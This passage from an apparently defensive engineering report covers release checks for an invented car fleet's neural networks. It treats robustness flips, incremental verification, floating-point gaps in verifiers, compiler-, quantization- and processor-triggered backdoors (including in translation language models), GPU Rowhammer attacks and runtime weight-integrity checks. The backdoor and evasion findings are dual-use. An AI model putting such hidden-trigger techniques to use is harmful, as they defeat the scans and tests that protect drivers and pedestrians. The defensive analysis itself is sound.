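RCAT did best on robustness, but the gain was tiny. The average rate of robustness flips fell from about 4.9% to 4.7%, a difference of roughly four of the 2,000 test images, and the rate rose in three of the ten updates. The PCT results show the danger of tracking only ordinary negative flips. In one update, PCT cut these from 3.27% to 1.12%, while robustness flips jumped from 5.25% to 40.35%.

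RCAT also takes more computing time, because training has to attack every image and run two extra models alongside the new one. Angioni and colleagues reduced this time by using a fast one-step attack. They also prove that a penalty against flips does not slow the rate at which a model improves with more data. The proof concerns averages over large samples and gives no guarantee for any individual image, and they say that RCAT reduces the problem but does not prevent it.

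Two later studies returned to ordinary flips. Ghiani and colleagues studied Android malware detectors that keep learning from new samples. After an update, the detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malware they had caught before, and PCT cut this by up to half. This is the closest parallel to a car's intrusion detector, where an update against new attacks could make it miss old ones. Neither this study nor the other, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, shows a better way to prevent robustness flips, so for now a carmaker should expect some and measure them.

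### Why new weights void an old proof

When an attack fails, that shows only that this attack failed. A proof covers every permitted alteration. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, write local robustness as

$$\forall z \in \mathcal{I}(x):\; N(z) \models \psi$$

In words, for every input $z$ in a region $\mathcal{I}(x)$ around the image $x$, the output of the network $N$ satisfies the condition $\psi$. Certified robustness with a limit of $\varepsilon$ per pixel is one case. A different region, allowing any content in a small patch, could cover the yellow square from the backdoor example, but only for the images that the proof includes.

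A small change to a network's weights can remove a protection that was proven for the old version. Suppose a network sees two pixel values, $a$ and $b$, and answers "stop sign" whenever its score $3a - 2b$ is above zero. An image with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.6$ scores 0.3. If an attacker can shift each value by up to 0.05, the worst case is $a = 0.45$ and $b = 0.65$, which scores 0.05. This proves that the attacker can't change the answer for that image. Now suppose retraining changes the first weight from 3 to 2.8. The original image still scores 0.2 and passes an accuracy test, but the worst case scores −0.04, so the attacker can change the answer. The old proof relied on the first weight being 3, so it doesn't apply to the retrained network.

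Small changes can leave the old protection intact. In the toy network, it holds as long as the first weight stays above about 2.89. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar limit for real networks, which depends on how much slack the old proof had and how large the network's internal signals can get. If a change exceeds that limit, the maker needs a new proof.

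### Reusing the plan of the old proof

Real networks are harder to analyse because most of those in this research use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A common method, branch and bound, alternates between two steps. The verifier first calculates a cautious lower bound on the score. If the bound is above zero, the property holds. If it isn't, and the verifier has not found a real counterexample, it picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative. Each case allows a tighter bound. The cases form a tree, and the proof is complete when every branch ends in a bound above zero.

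Incremental verification saves this tree and uses it on the updated network. The tool that Ugare and colleagues built, IVAN, works as follows:

1. It records which neurons the verifier split for the old network and how much each split tightened the bound.
2. It removes the splits that helped little.
3. It starts on the new network from the ends of the shortened tree, skipping the steps that led there, and calculates each bound afresh with the new weights.
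4. Where a bound falls short, it splits further and prefers neurons that worked well before.

The result is a complete proof for the new network. A badly matched tree costs time but cannot make a false statement look proved.

IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch on image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. In the best case, it cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, but it saved almost no time on easy proofs. The speedup also shrank as the new network differed more from the old one. When Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight by 2%, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2 times as fast, but at 10% it was slower than verification from scratch on four of five networks.

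*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) improves on this by first checking the branches most likely to contain a counterexample. On 1,445 problems, its tool was much faster than IVAN when the new network had lost the property and about as fast when the network had kept it. This suits release testing, since a maker wants to find out early that a protection has been lost.

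These speed-ups may not carry over to an ordinary model release. The main tests altered networks by rounding their weights or deleting some of them, not by retraining on new data. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), motivated by automated driving, considered retraining, but with very small adjustments. The saved tree also refers to particular neurons, so a new version with a different architecture, such as an extra layer, has to be verified from scratch.

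### Reusing work on one unchanged network

Other methods save effort across related checks of a single network. For example, a verifier may test a dozen limits in turn to find the largest alteration that version 2 can withstand on one image.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, March 2026) presents a way to speed up such searches. When the verifier finds that a combination of active and inactive neurons cannot lead to a wrong answer for any permitted input, it records the combination as a conflict. A combination ruled out for alterations of up to 4 steps per pixel is also ruled out for alterations of up to 3, so the verifier can skip it when searching the smaller range. On a small digit classifier, this cut the average search from 316 to 234 seconds, but the verifier still finished only 185 of 1,000 searches in the time allowed,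 compared with 160 without the method. On a different task, which divides a hard problem into smaller input regions, the verifier was 1.92 times as fast with the method.

Fischer and colleagues reuse proof work across different kinds of input alteration. To prove that no 2-by-2-pixel patch can fool a digit classifier, a verifier has to check 729 positions per image. Their method first proves that a set of intermediate values inside the network is safe. If all the values that a patch can produce fall within that set, the check for that position ends early. This happened for about 94% of positions and cut the time per image from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds.

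A team cannot safely reuse these results for a new version. A conflict is derived from the old weights, so a verifier that reused it for new weights could skip a case in which the protection fails. IVAN avoids this problem because it uses a saved tree only as a plan and recalculates everything the proof depends on. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also uses IVAN's idea of restarting from the ends of an earlier tree, but applies it to successive questions about one network. For version 2, a maker could use the tree from version 1 to renew each old proof, then use conflicts found in version 2 to work out how much further each protection extends.

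### How far proofs reach for driving models

The image classifiers in IVAN's tests had 512 to 9,508 neurons, and the collision-avoidance networks had 300. A network that interprets several road cameras at once is far larger, and a single 1,920 by 1,080 frame has about 2,000 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and the number of possible splits doubles with each additional neuron. A twofold or threefold speedup from reuse does little to make verification feasible for such a large network.

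Verifying a network in parts may help more. Duong et al. (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, verify each part separately under assumptions about what passes between the parts. They report proving nearly seven times as many properties as the best existing tools in a test with 7 networks and 140 properties.

Networks that are easy to verify can be inaccurate. Fischer and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to withstand adversarial patches, and it classified only 48.8% of unaltered images correctly. They could prove that it resisted 2-by-2 patches for 29% of the images.

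The permitted alterations are also narrow. A limit of 2 steps per pixel covers faint noise but not rain, glare or a dirty lens, and a sticker on a real sign would usually cover more than four pixels. Fischer and colleagues also handle rotations, which are closer to real driving conditions. But each of these proofs applies to one stored image, so even a thousand of them do not cover the next frame from the car's camera. Each proof also concerns a single label, while a detector has to find several objects and place them correctly.

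The methods tested here cannot produce end-to-end proofs for the fleet's main detector, so checks on it have to rely mainly on flip tests. Proofs are more realistic for small networks, such as a traffic-sign classifier that receives a cropped image, or a compact intrusion detector. The best candidates are decision networks with only a few inputs. IVAN checked properties of the aircraft networks over whole ranges of inputs, with no need to pick individual examples. A comparable property for a car might be that a small braking network never recommends acceleration when the measured gap is below a set distance.

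### A rule for releasing version 2

The maker of the invented fleet could require three things before it signs version 2:

1. **No failures on fixed regression cases.** These are scenes that version 1 handles and that every later version must handle as well, such as the marked stop signs and situations from past incidents. The team keeps them out of the training data, since otherwise a pass might only show that the model had memorised them.
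2. **A limit on flips.** The team runs both versions on the same large test set, with and without attacks, and gives the attacks the same limits and computing time for each version. It sets one limit for all images and stricter ones for groups such as pedestrians at night.
3. **Renewed proofs for critical properties.** The verifier proves each property again for the new weights. If it runs out of time, the property counts as unproved. If it finds a counterexample, the team adds that input to the regression cases.

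The flip limit is the hardest to set. A 1% limit on robustness flips would have ruled out all ten updates in the RCAT experiments, with or without RCAT. In the example with 10,000 images, rejecting the update would preserve 400 protections but forgo 700 new ones. A sensible compromise is to allow some flips overall, tolerate none in the fixed cases and have people review every flip in the critical groups. The maker should set these limits before it sees the results, because a team with a finished model and a deadline will be tempted to accept a 4% flip rate.

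The test set needs enough images of each small group to check the limit. If it contains 300 images of cyclists at night and none flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 such images with no flips. A staged release can reveal some of the flips that the test set missed.

All three requirements apply to the trained weights before compilation. Compilation can change a model's outputs, so the team should at least repeat the regression cases on both of the fleet's inference engines.

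## Checking the compiled model that each car runs

The release tests check version 2's trained weights, but each car runs a model compiled from them. This conversion causes small differences, which are usually harmless. However, an attacker who knows how the maker will convert a model can give it hidden behaviour that appears only after conversion.

### From trained weights to an executable

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, describe two stages of compilation. The front end turns the model into a graph of operations and simplifies the graph, for example by fusing neighbouring operations so that the processor fetches data from memory less often. The back end then adapts each operation to the chip and generates the code. In their small example, the original model computes

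$$\frac{(0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}}$$

and the compiler works out the constants in advance, which leaves $0.1x + 0.2$. The two formulas are equal on paper. A computer rounds after each operation, though, and the two versions round at different points, so their results can differ in the last digits.

Engineers often quantize a model as well, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. In the simplest form, a weight $w$ becomes

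$$\hat w = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s),$$

where $s$ is the step between neighbouring values. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1.27. With 8 bits the step is 0.01, so a weight of 0.3742 becomes 0.37. With 4 bits the step is about 0.18, and the same weight becomes 0.36. Every weight between 0.365 and 0.375 turns into 0.37 at 8 bits, so many different trained models can end up as the same quantized model.

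The loss of accuracy from quantization is hard to predict. In *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025), 8-bit quantization left the accuracy of two image classifiers unchanged. Simulated 4-bit quantization reduced one classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.8% to 52.7%, but the accuracy of a classifier of the same design for German traffic signs fell only from 96.0% to 95.6%.

### How precision and order change a sum

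A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Just above $2^{24}$, which is 16,777,216, it can represent only even numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to show the effect of precision:

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the computer gets 0 for $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ because it rounds $2^{24} + 1$ back to $2^{24}$. With 64 bits, it gets the correct answer, 1. The result also depends on the order of operations, since the 32-bit computer gets 1 if it subtracts first, as in $(2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1$.

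A graphics processor adds thousands of products in parallel, and its hardware and software determine how it groups them. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) summed the squares of 10,000 entries of 0.01 on two NVIDIA processors. The exact answer is 1, but an A100 returned about 0.99999994 and the newer H100 about 0.99999905.

Such differences rarely change a model's answer. Chen, Peng and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with three compilers for two processors and compared each compiled model with the original on 100 images. The scores always differed, but by less than one millionth, and the predicted labels always agreed. They call this observable decision equivalence, which means that the models agree on the tested inputs.

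### Theoretical and practical soundness

A proof about a network usually concerns the function its weights define when computed with exact real numbers. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of that function. They call it practically sound if everything it proves is also true of every output the deployed program can produce, given its precision, order of operations and any variation from run to run. They argue that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, so a proof renewed for version 2's weights may not hold for either of that version's engines.

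Their argument starts from interval arithmetic, which many verifiers use. The verifier carries a lower and an upper bound through each operation and always rounds outwards, so the exact result stays between the bounds. If it evaluates $1 + 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24}$ from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, every step is exact and it returns 2. A program that starts with $2^{24}$, adds the ones separately and then subtracts $2^{24}$ loses both ones to rounding and returns 0, which is outside the verifier's bounds.

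Szász and colleagues prove that the bounds cover the program's output if the verifier uses the same order of operations and numerical precision as the program. If the order is unknown or can vary, no such guarantee exists. Sorting the numbers by size does not solve the problem, and the researchers suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable in general.

To test real verifiers, researchers gave a handwritten-digit classifier hidden behaviour that depends on the computing environment. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at the other. Three more versions behaved differently depending on the order in which numbers were added. Across eight combinations of software, processor and batch size (the number of images processed at once), the first of these three failed in five, the second in one and the third in none.

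Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on these networks. All ten configurations detected the easiest order-dependent backdoor. Four detected the second, which the team attributes to luck. None detected the third or the backdoor that depends on precision. The third never became active, so it is the weakest evidence of practical danger, but a practically sound verifier would still have to cover it.

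These networks were designed to be malicious, and the danger seems much smaller for ordinary ones, according to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). Murray searched for false certificates from a formally verified tool that assumes exact arithmetic. On three ordinary image classifiers, rounding invalidated certificates only for image changes far too small to matter in practice. The search found no false certificates at the limits on image changes researchers normally use.

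Murray then altered the classifiers so that their internal values became huge and cancelled out at the end, which magnified the rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now demonstrably false. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. A carmaker can probably tolerate the gap between exact arithmetic and the rounded arithmetic that the car performs in a model it trained itself, but not in one from a supplier it doesn't trust.

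The same paper offers a remedy for small networks. Let $\hat m$ be the lead of the winning class over a rival, as the computer calculates it, and let $L$ limit how fast that lead can change as the image changes. For alterations up to a total size of $\varepsilon$, the certificate requires

$$\hat m - L\varepsilon - (E_1 + E_2) > 0,$$

where $E_1$ bounds the rounding error for the original image and $E_2$ the error for any permitted altered one. The error bound holds whatever the order of additions. On four of five image classifiers, 32-bit arithmetic preserved at least 98.3% of the verified accuracy that the tool achieved under exact arithmetic. On CIFAR-10 it preserved 76.6%. Each check took milliseconds on a laptop. The tool covers only simple fully connected networks, it certifies nothing at 16 bits, and its theory leaves out fused operations and chip-specific code, both of which are common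 in a car's engine.

Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another possible solution. Fixed-point numbers are whole numbers with an agreed scale, such as hundredths. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order unless the total exceeds the available range, and the rounding error from quantization has a known limit. A verifier's results could then hold for the deployed program. This approach would suit small decision networks best, but an engine that keeps even a few layers in floating point would still have the original problem. Szász and colleagues did not build or test a fixed-point verifier.

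### Models that turn malicious after conversion

Four groups have used model conversion as an attack. Chen, Peng and colleagues prepared models that unmodified compilers turned into backdoored ones. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, did the same with standard quantization methods. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, started with clean models and tampered with the quantization tool so that it inserted backdoors. Möller and colleagues prepared models that misclassify a chosen image on one type of graphics processor but not on another.

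| What activates the behaviour | Models | Before | After | Effect on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Six image classifiers, three compilers, two processors | The trigger works about as often as chance | The trigger works in 96.6–100% of cases | The original and compiled models agree on at least 99.9% |
| Quantization | Two English–Ukrainian translation models | No friend-or-foe terms swapped | 56–83% swapped at 8 bits, 82–85% at 4 bits | Translation score (BLEU, out of 100) falls by 2–6 points |
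| A tampered quantization tool | Three designs of image classifier, each on three datasets | The trigger works in 0–31% of cases | 35–99.9% at 8 bits, 78–100% at 4 bits | Accuracy at most 1.9 points below normal quantization at 4 bits, but up to 33 points below at 8 bits |
| A different processor | Three image classifiers, five NVIDIA processors | Correct answer on one processor | Wrong answer on the other in about 94% of attempts or more | Models keep a median of 99.8% of their accuracy |

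The compiler attack is the closest to a carmaker's workflow. Four backdoor detectors scored the prepared models about the same as clean ones before compilation. The attack also had a 100% success rate on a small classifier compiled with TensorRT, the NVIDIA compiler that also builds engines for cars, although the test used a workstation processor. The prepared models were up to three percentage points less accurate than clean ones, but a buyer would need a clean model for comparison to notice the difference.

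Chen, Peng and colleagues could also target a single combination of compiler and processor. One model's trigger worked in 99.8% of cases when a particular compiler had built the model for a graphics processor, but in only about 11% with five other combinations, roughly the chance rate for ten classes. They also searched 100 popular public models in which nobody had planted a trigger. In 31 of them they found natural triggers, patterns that made the compiled model's answer differ from the original's. The search looked for inputs on which a model's two best answers were almost tied, so these cases are weak evidence of how often ordinary images would cause such differences.

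The quantization attack works because many trained models round to the same quantized one, so an attacker can make the full-precision weights look harmless without changing the quantized model. The results depend strongly on the quantization method. Dardini and colleagues prepared two models for one 8-bit method, and with that method the models swapped 84% and 86% of the terms. With a 4-bit method, they swapped 46% and 5%. The experiments used artificial military messages, which may have made the swaps easier to learn, and a strict quality check might have caught the lower translation scores. Neither model was a driving model, but two of the other studies show similar effects in image classifiers.

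When an attacker tampers with the tool, the source model is clean, so even a perfect examination of it would find nothing. The attacker needs to control only the code that decides whether each weight rounds up or down. At 8 bits, rounding can change each weight less, so the attack often failed or damaged accuracy. One classifier's accuracy fell from 53.4% to 20.5%, which any acceptance test would catch. But a vision transformer lost at most about half a percentage point of accuracy at 8 bits, while the trigger worked in more than 98% of cases.

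The processor-dependent attack is narrower because it affects only images that the attacker selected in advance. It became ineffective with more than four such images in one model. Möller and colleagues tested data-centre and workstation processors, not automotive ones. They also found that one extra training step on clean data cut the attack's success rate to 6% or less, and three steps cut it to below 1%. The extra training creates new weights, so a carmaker would have to do it before the release tests.

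### Looking for backdoors after quantization

Scanning the compiled model for backdoors may miss them. Pandey and Ye tested five published defences on image classifiers before and after quantization. They used one well-known attack, in which a small white square in the corner of an image makes the model choose a particular class. After 8-bit quantization, none of the defences detected the backdoor, but the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.

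Four of the five defences had already missed the backdoor at full precision, possibly because Pandey and Ye used the standard settings without tuning. The drop that the paper describes as a failure of all five therefore comes from one defence, Neural Cleanse, on two models. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that pushes every image into a given class, and an unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. On the original CIFAR-10 model, the attacked class needed a pattern of size 216, compared with a median of 282. On the 8-bit model, the search returned exactly 27.9 for every class. The search itself seems to have broken down, because it relies on gradients that quantization disrupts. At 4 bits, Neural Cleanse still worked on the traffic-sign model but failed on the CIFAR-10 model.

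The study used only two small datasets, one model design and one simple attack, so its results don't show how quantization affects defences in general. They do support running backdoor scans on the full-precision weights, where the scans are more likely to work. Those scans can't find a backdoor that quantization activates or a tampered tool inserts later, so the maker also has to test the compiled models.

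### Two engines for the invented fleet

Suppose version 2 is compiled into an 8-bit engine for the 4,000 older cars and a 16-bit floating-point engine for the 6,000 newer ones. Each engine detects a pedestrian when its score exceeds 0.5. For a distant pedestrian at dusk, the trained model gives 0.56, the newer engine 0.55 and the older engine 0.47. A test on the newer computer would pass, but the 4,000 older cars would miss the pedestrian.

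A pass on either the older or the newer computer would be little evidence about the other, because a supplier could aim a backdoor at either one. The maker can reuse its test images and its scans of the source weights, but it needs separate test results for each compiled engine.

The same model can also behave differently in cars with the same computer. Szász and colleagues switched a backdoor on or off by changing only the batch size. Möller and colleagues did so in some of their models by dividing one processor into virtual parts. The test computer therefore needs the same runtime, drivers and settings as the cars, and the maker has to repeat the tests when any of these change.

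### A procedure for each engine

1. Control the toolchain. The maker fixes the versions of the compiler, the quantization tool and their libraries, checks their signatures and runs them on an isolated build server. It also keeps the images that it uses to calibrate the quantization. This addresses tampered tools, but an unmodified compiler can still activate a backdoor in a supplier's model.
2. Build reproducibly where possible. Two teams build the engine separately from the same inputs and compare the hashes. If they match, an intruder would have had to compromise both builds in the same way. With NVIDIA's builder, whose choices can vary between builds, matching files may require fixing those choices in advance. If that is impossible, the maker keeps one build and tests that one.
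3. Test every final engine on its target hardware. The regression cases and flip tests from the release rule run again on both computers. Attack tests are harder here because a compiled engine usually lacks the functions for calculating gradients. The team can create altered images with the source model and replay them on the engine, although this may miss weaknesses that exist only in the engine.
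4. Compare the outputs of each engine with those of the source model, and investigate any difference beyond a tolerance set in advance.
5. Sign the exact file that passed. The team records the hash before testing and signs that hash afterwards, with no rebuild in between.

The tolerance in step 4 needs a justification, because every honest engine fails if it is too tight and the check is worthless if it is too loose. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking neural-network results from other machines, bases its tolerances on both the worst-case errors that the floating-point standard permits and percentiles of the errors that occur in practice.

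Worst-case limits are useful only at higher precision. For a sum of $n$ products, Murray uses the standard bound

$$\gamma_n = (1+u)^n - 1,$$

where $u$ is $2^{-24}$ for 32-bit numbers and $2^{-11}$ for 16-bit ones. The error can be at most $\gamma_n$ times the total size of the products, ignoring their signs. With 1,000 products, that is about 0.006% at 32 bits and 63% at 16 bits. A tolerance of 63% would accept almost anything, so the 16-bit engine needs a measured tolerance. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, which makes the real errors much smaller.

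The team should measure typical errors on a model that it trained itself. A supplier's model could be designed to have abnormally large rounding errors, like Murray's altered classifiers, and a tolerance based on that model would allow them. Comparing the supplier's model with a 64-bit run would reveal these errors.

Quantization changes the weights of the 8-bit engine, so rounding in the sums accounts for only a small part of its difference from the original model. For this engine, the maker should limit how much decisions may change, such as how many pedestrians the engine misses that the original model detects and how far its boxes move. Images with scores close to 0.5 need special attention because a small difference in score can change the result.

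### Why a small average difference is not enough

Suppose an engine's scores differ from the source model's by 0.001 on average over 100,000 ordinary images. If one of those images contained a trigger that shifted the score by 0.9, the average would rise only to about 0.00101. The team should therefore look at the largest differences and at every changed decision. These checks will still miss the trigger if no test image contains it. In the compiler attack, the compiled and source models agreed on at least 99.9% of ordinary images, yet the trigger nearly always worked.

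Testing more ordinary images does not solve this, because an 8-by-8-pixel colour patch, the size that Chen, Peng and colleagues used in their main tests, has 192 colour values with 256 possible levels each, or $256^{192}$ possible patterns. The team has a better chance if it searches for inputs that bring the source model close to a tie and runs them on both engines, much as the search of public models did. This search may still miss a trigger that the attacker designed to leave no trace in the source model.

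The maker can also make the conversion harder to predict, for example by choosing a compiler or quantization method that the supplier does not expect. Results for translation models suggest that this sometimes helps a great deal, but it is not reliable. One classifier that Chen, Peng and colleagues prepared for a single compiler and processor remained fully backdoored in every other combination they tried.

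## Checking that a model stays unaltered while the car runs

After a car verifies version 2's engine and starts to drive, it may run the detector for hours from a copy of the weights in working memory. The signature covers the file in storage, so it does not detect changes to that copy.

### The gap between checking and using

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes how a gap arises between checking a model and using it on a computer with a separate graphics processor (GPU). The main processor hashes the model, compares the result with the expected value, and then sends the weights over an internal connection to the GPU's own memory. An attacker who can reach that connection or that memory can alter the weights after the check has passed, which is known as a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

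Weights can also change later, while the network is in use. Malware with enough privileges can overwrite them, and a malicious component inside the computer may be able to write to memory without going through the main processor. Memory can also fail by accident. It stores each bit as a small electric charge, which a defective cell or stray radiation can alter, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse.

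Rowhammer is a way to cause such flips on purpose. Memory cells lie in rows, and opening one row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows near it. A program that opens its own rows often enough between two refreshes can flip a bit in a nearby row that belongs to another program. The usual access rules don't stop this, because the attacker never writes to the other program's memory.

The damage depends on which bit flips. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. If the lowest digit bit of the weight 0.5 flips, the weight becomes about 0.5005, which hardly matters. If the highest exponent bit flips, the weight becomes 32,768 and outweighs everything else the neuron adds up.

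### GPUHammer

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a GPU with its own memory, an NVIDIA A6000 workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They flipped eight bits across the four memory banks they attacked, with at least one in each bank.

They then used four of these flips against five well-known image classifiers with 16-bit weights. For each classifier, they shifted the weights in memory up to 50 times so that the weak bit fell on a different weight each time, which took about half an hour. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit and cut average accuracy from 71.3% to about 0.1%. The other two hit digit bits and had almost no effect. These are the worst results from 50 attempts, but with one of the damaging flips, the classifiers lost over 99% of their accuracy on average within eight attempts. No flip fell on the highest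 exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so models stored at that precision were not seriously damaged.

The attacker needs considerable access. Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker could run a program with ordinary user rights on the same GPU as the victim, and that both programs had data in the same memory bank. The attack also required error correction to be off and the memory manager to give freed memory immediately to the next program.

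### The GPU attacks of 2026

Three more attacks, made public by April 2026, targeted page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory a program can use. A flipped page-table entry can open up the memory of every program on the GPU, so the harm can extend beyond the one model that a flipped weight would damage.

The most powerful of the three is *GPUBreach* (2026), which again used an A6000. A program without special rights gained read and write access to all of the GPU's memory and could tamper with code unnoticed. A check that covers only the weights would miss this tampering. The attack then used flaws in NVIDIA's driver to take over the whole computer. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* explains that the attack works even when the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory each device can reach, is switched on.

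The other two attacks, GeForge and GDDRHammer, needed the IOMMU to be off. Accounts differ on how much access GDDRHammer gives an attacker. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, GDDRHammer does not provide an administrator's command line. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes its developers as saying they gained access to all of the main processor's memory, which they call a complete compromise of the machine.

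Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports tests on 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory, most of which proved vulnerable. The results so far depend strongly on the type of memory:

| Memory type | Processors tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | A6000 (workstation) | 8 flips with GPUHammer, 202 with GeForge |
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060 | 1,171 flips with GeForge |
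| GDDR6 | RTX 3080 (laptop) | No flips with GPUHammer |
| GDDR6X and GDDR7 | Newer cards | No successful attack in the GeForge and GDDRHammer tests |
| HBM2e | A100 (data centre) | No flips with GPUHammer |

Error correction (ECC) stores extra bits with the data, so the memory controller can repair a single flipped bit in a group and detect two. Lin and colleagues found that switching it on would stop their attack. On the A6000, ECC takes up 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3–10%. Many consumer GPUs don't offer it. ECC can fail if three or more bits flip in the same group. In September 2026, *GPUThor* reported an attack on GPUs with ECC switched on. To cause more flips, this attack opens some rows in its pattern more often than others, whereas earlier attacks mostly opened them equally often.

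All these results come from workstation, desktop, laptop and data-centre hardware, so they don't show that anyone can flip bits in an automotive computer. Many car computers use LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, which is also vulnerable. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier attack on phones with LPDDR3, and tests in which bits in LPDDR4 flipped after only about 4,800 row openings, compared with 12,300 on their A6000. Getting a hostile program onto the driving computer is probably the harder step in a car. According to heise online, the risk is greatest in the cloud, where customers share hardware. In the invented fleet, the roadside server is therefore a more likely target than the cars, especially if its operator rents out spare capacity.

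### Hashing the weights in memory

The most direct check is to read the weights back from memory, hash them and compare the result with a reference. The weights don't change in normal use, so any mismatch means something has gone wrong. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that a main processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each. At that speed, hashing a 500-megabyte detector would take about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. A car could easily do this at start-up, but repeating it every second would keep a processor core busy for about 20 to 40 percent of the time and compete with the cameras for access to memory.

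Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing the model on the GPU, which can read its memory perhaps ten times as fast. They expect this to cut the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. They also want to prevent changes to the model between the check and its use, but the paper's example code reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, so an attacker could swap the file in between. The design's protection against malware that fakes the result depends on a secure link between the GPU and a TEE, which they describe as a future hardware feature.

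Checking a random sample of the weights costs less. Suppose the detector's weights form 100 equal blocks. Each second, the car picks five at random and compares their hashes with stored ones, much like checking single leaves of a hash tree. If one block has changed, each check misses it with a probability of 95%, so the change survives $r$ checks with probability

$$P = 0.95^{r}.$$

| Time since the change | Chance that it is still undetected | Distance travelled at 30 m/s |
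|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 95% | 30 m |
| 20 seconds | 36% | 600 m |
| 60 seconds | 4.6% | 1.8 km |
| 90 seconds | 1.0% | 2.7 km |

When the car picks blocks independently at random, an altered block waits an average of 20 seconds to be checked. The car could rule out very long waits by shuffling the 100 blocks, checking them five at a time and reshuffling after 20 seconds. It would then catch any lasting change within 40 seconds. However, malware that can watch the checks would know that it can alter a block the car has just checked without being caught until the next shuffle. With independent random picks, the car could check any block again at any time.

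Malware that controls the hashing program can defeat both forms of hashing by returning the expected answer. It can also restore the original weights just before a check if it knows when the check will happen.

### Test inputs that reveal changes

A different approach is to run the network on test images and compare its answers with the recorded ones. Ordinary images work badly, because an attacker usually tries to leave the answers to them unchanged. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, therefore designed "sensitive samples", which look almost like normal images but whose answers shift when the weights change even slightly. For a network $f$ with weights $W$, they adjust an image $x$ to increase

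$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\rVert_F^2,$$

the combined squared sensitivity of all the outputs to all the weights. They then choose a few images that together activate as many neurons as possible, since a change to a weight that feeds only inactive neurons would not show.

In one test, He and colleagues retrained a traffic-sign classifier to misread stop signs while still recognising all other signs. A single sensitive image revealed the change in 88% of trials, and two revealed it in nearly all. Two ordinary images revealed it in only 10.6%. In another test, on a very small network, the method detected over 95% of cases in which 1% of the weights had been randomly changed. The smallest change they tried affected 0.1% of the weights, so the results don't show how well the method would find a single flipped bit. Ordinary images would clearly reveal a flip like the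 worst ones in GPUHammer, but a carefully chosen flip with a small effect might escape detection.

The maker needs the weights to design the images, but anyone who can run the model can then perform the check. The check suits a car because the images pass through the same weights and code as the camera frames. He and colleagues report no false alarms, on the assumption that an unaltered model always gives identical answers. The maker would have to record the answers separately for each of the fleet's two engines, using the cars' runtime settings, and design new images for every version of the model.

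### Measuring power

Paul and Zuzak (2025), in *Michscan*, check a model by measuring the processor's supply voltage, without reading the model's weights or outputs. A processor's power use depends slightly on the numbers it handles, so altered weights leave a trace in the voltage. On a small microcontroller, they recorded 500 runs of the unaltered model on one fixed input and filtered out most of the noise. They chose one run as a template and measured how closely the others resembled it. Later, they compared new runs with the template and tested statistically whether the similarity had shifted.

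With five runs per check, the method detected all 1,200 altered models and raised no false alarms in 400 trials with unaltered ones. In a separate test, it also detected changes to a single bit. Three runs were too few. The method then detected 9% to 84% of the altered models, depending on the model and the attack, and wrongly flagged 26% to 77% of the unaltered ones.

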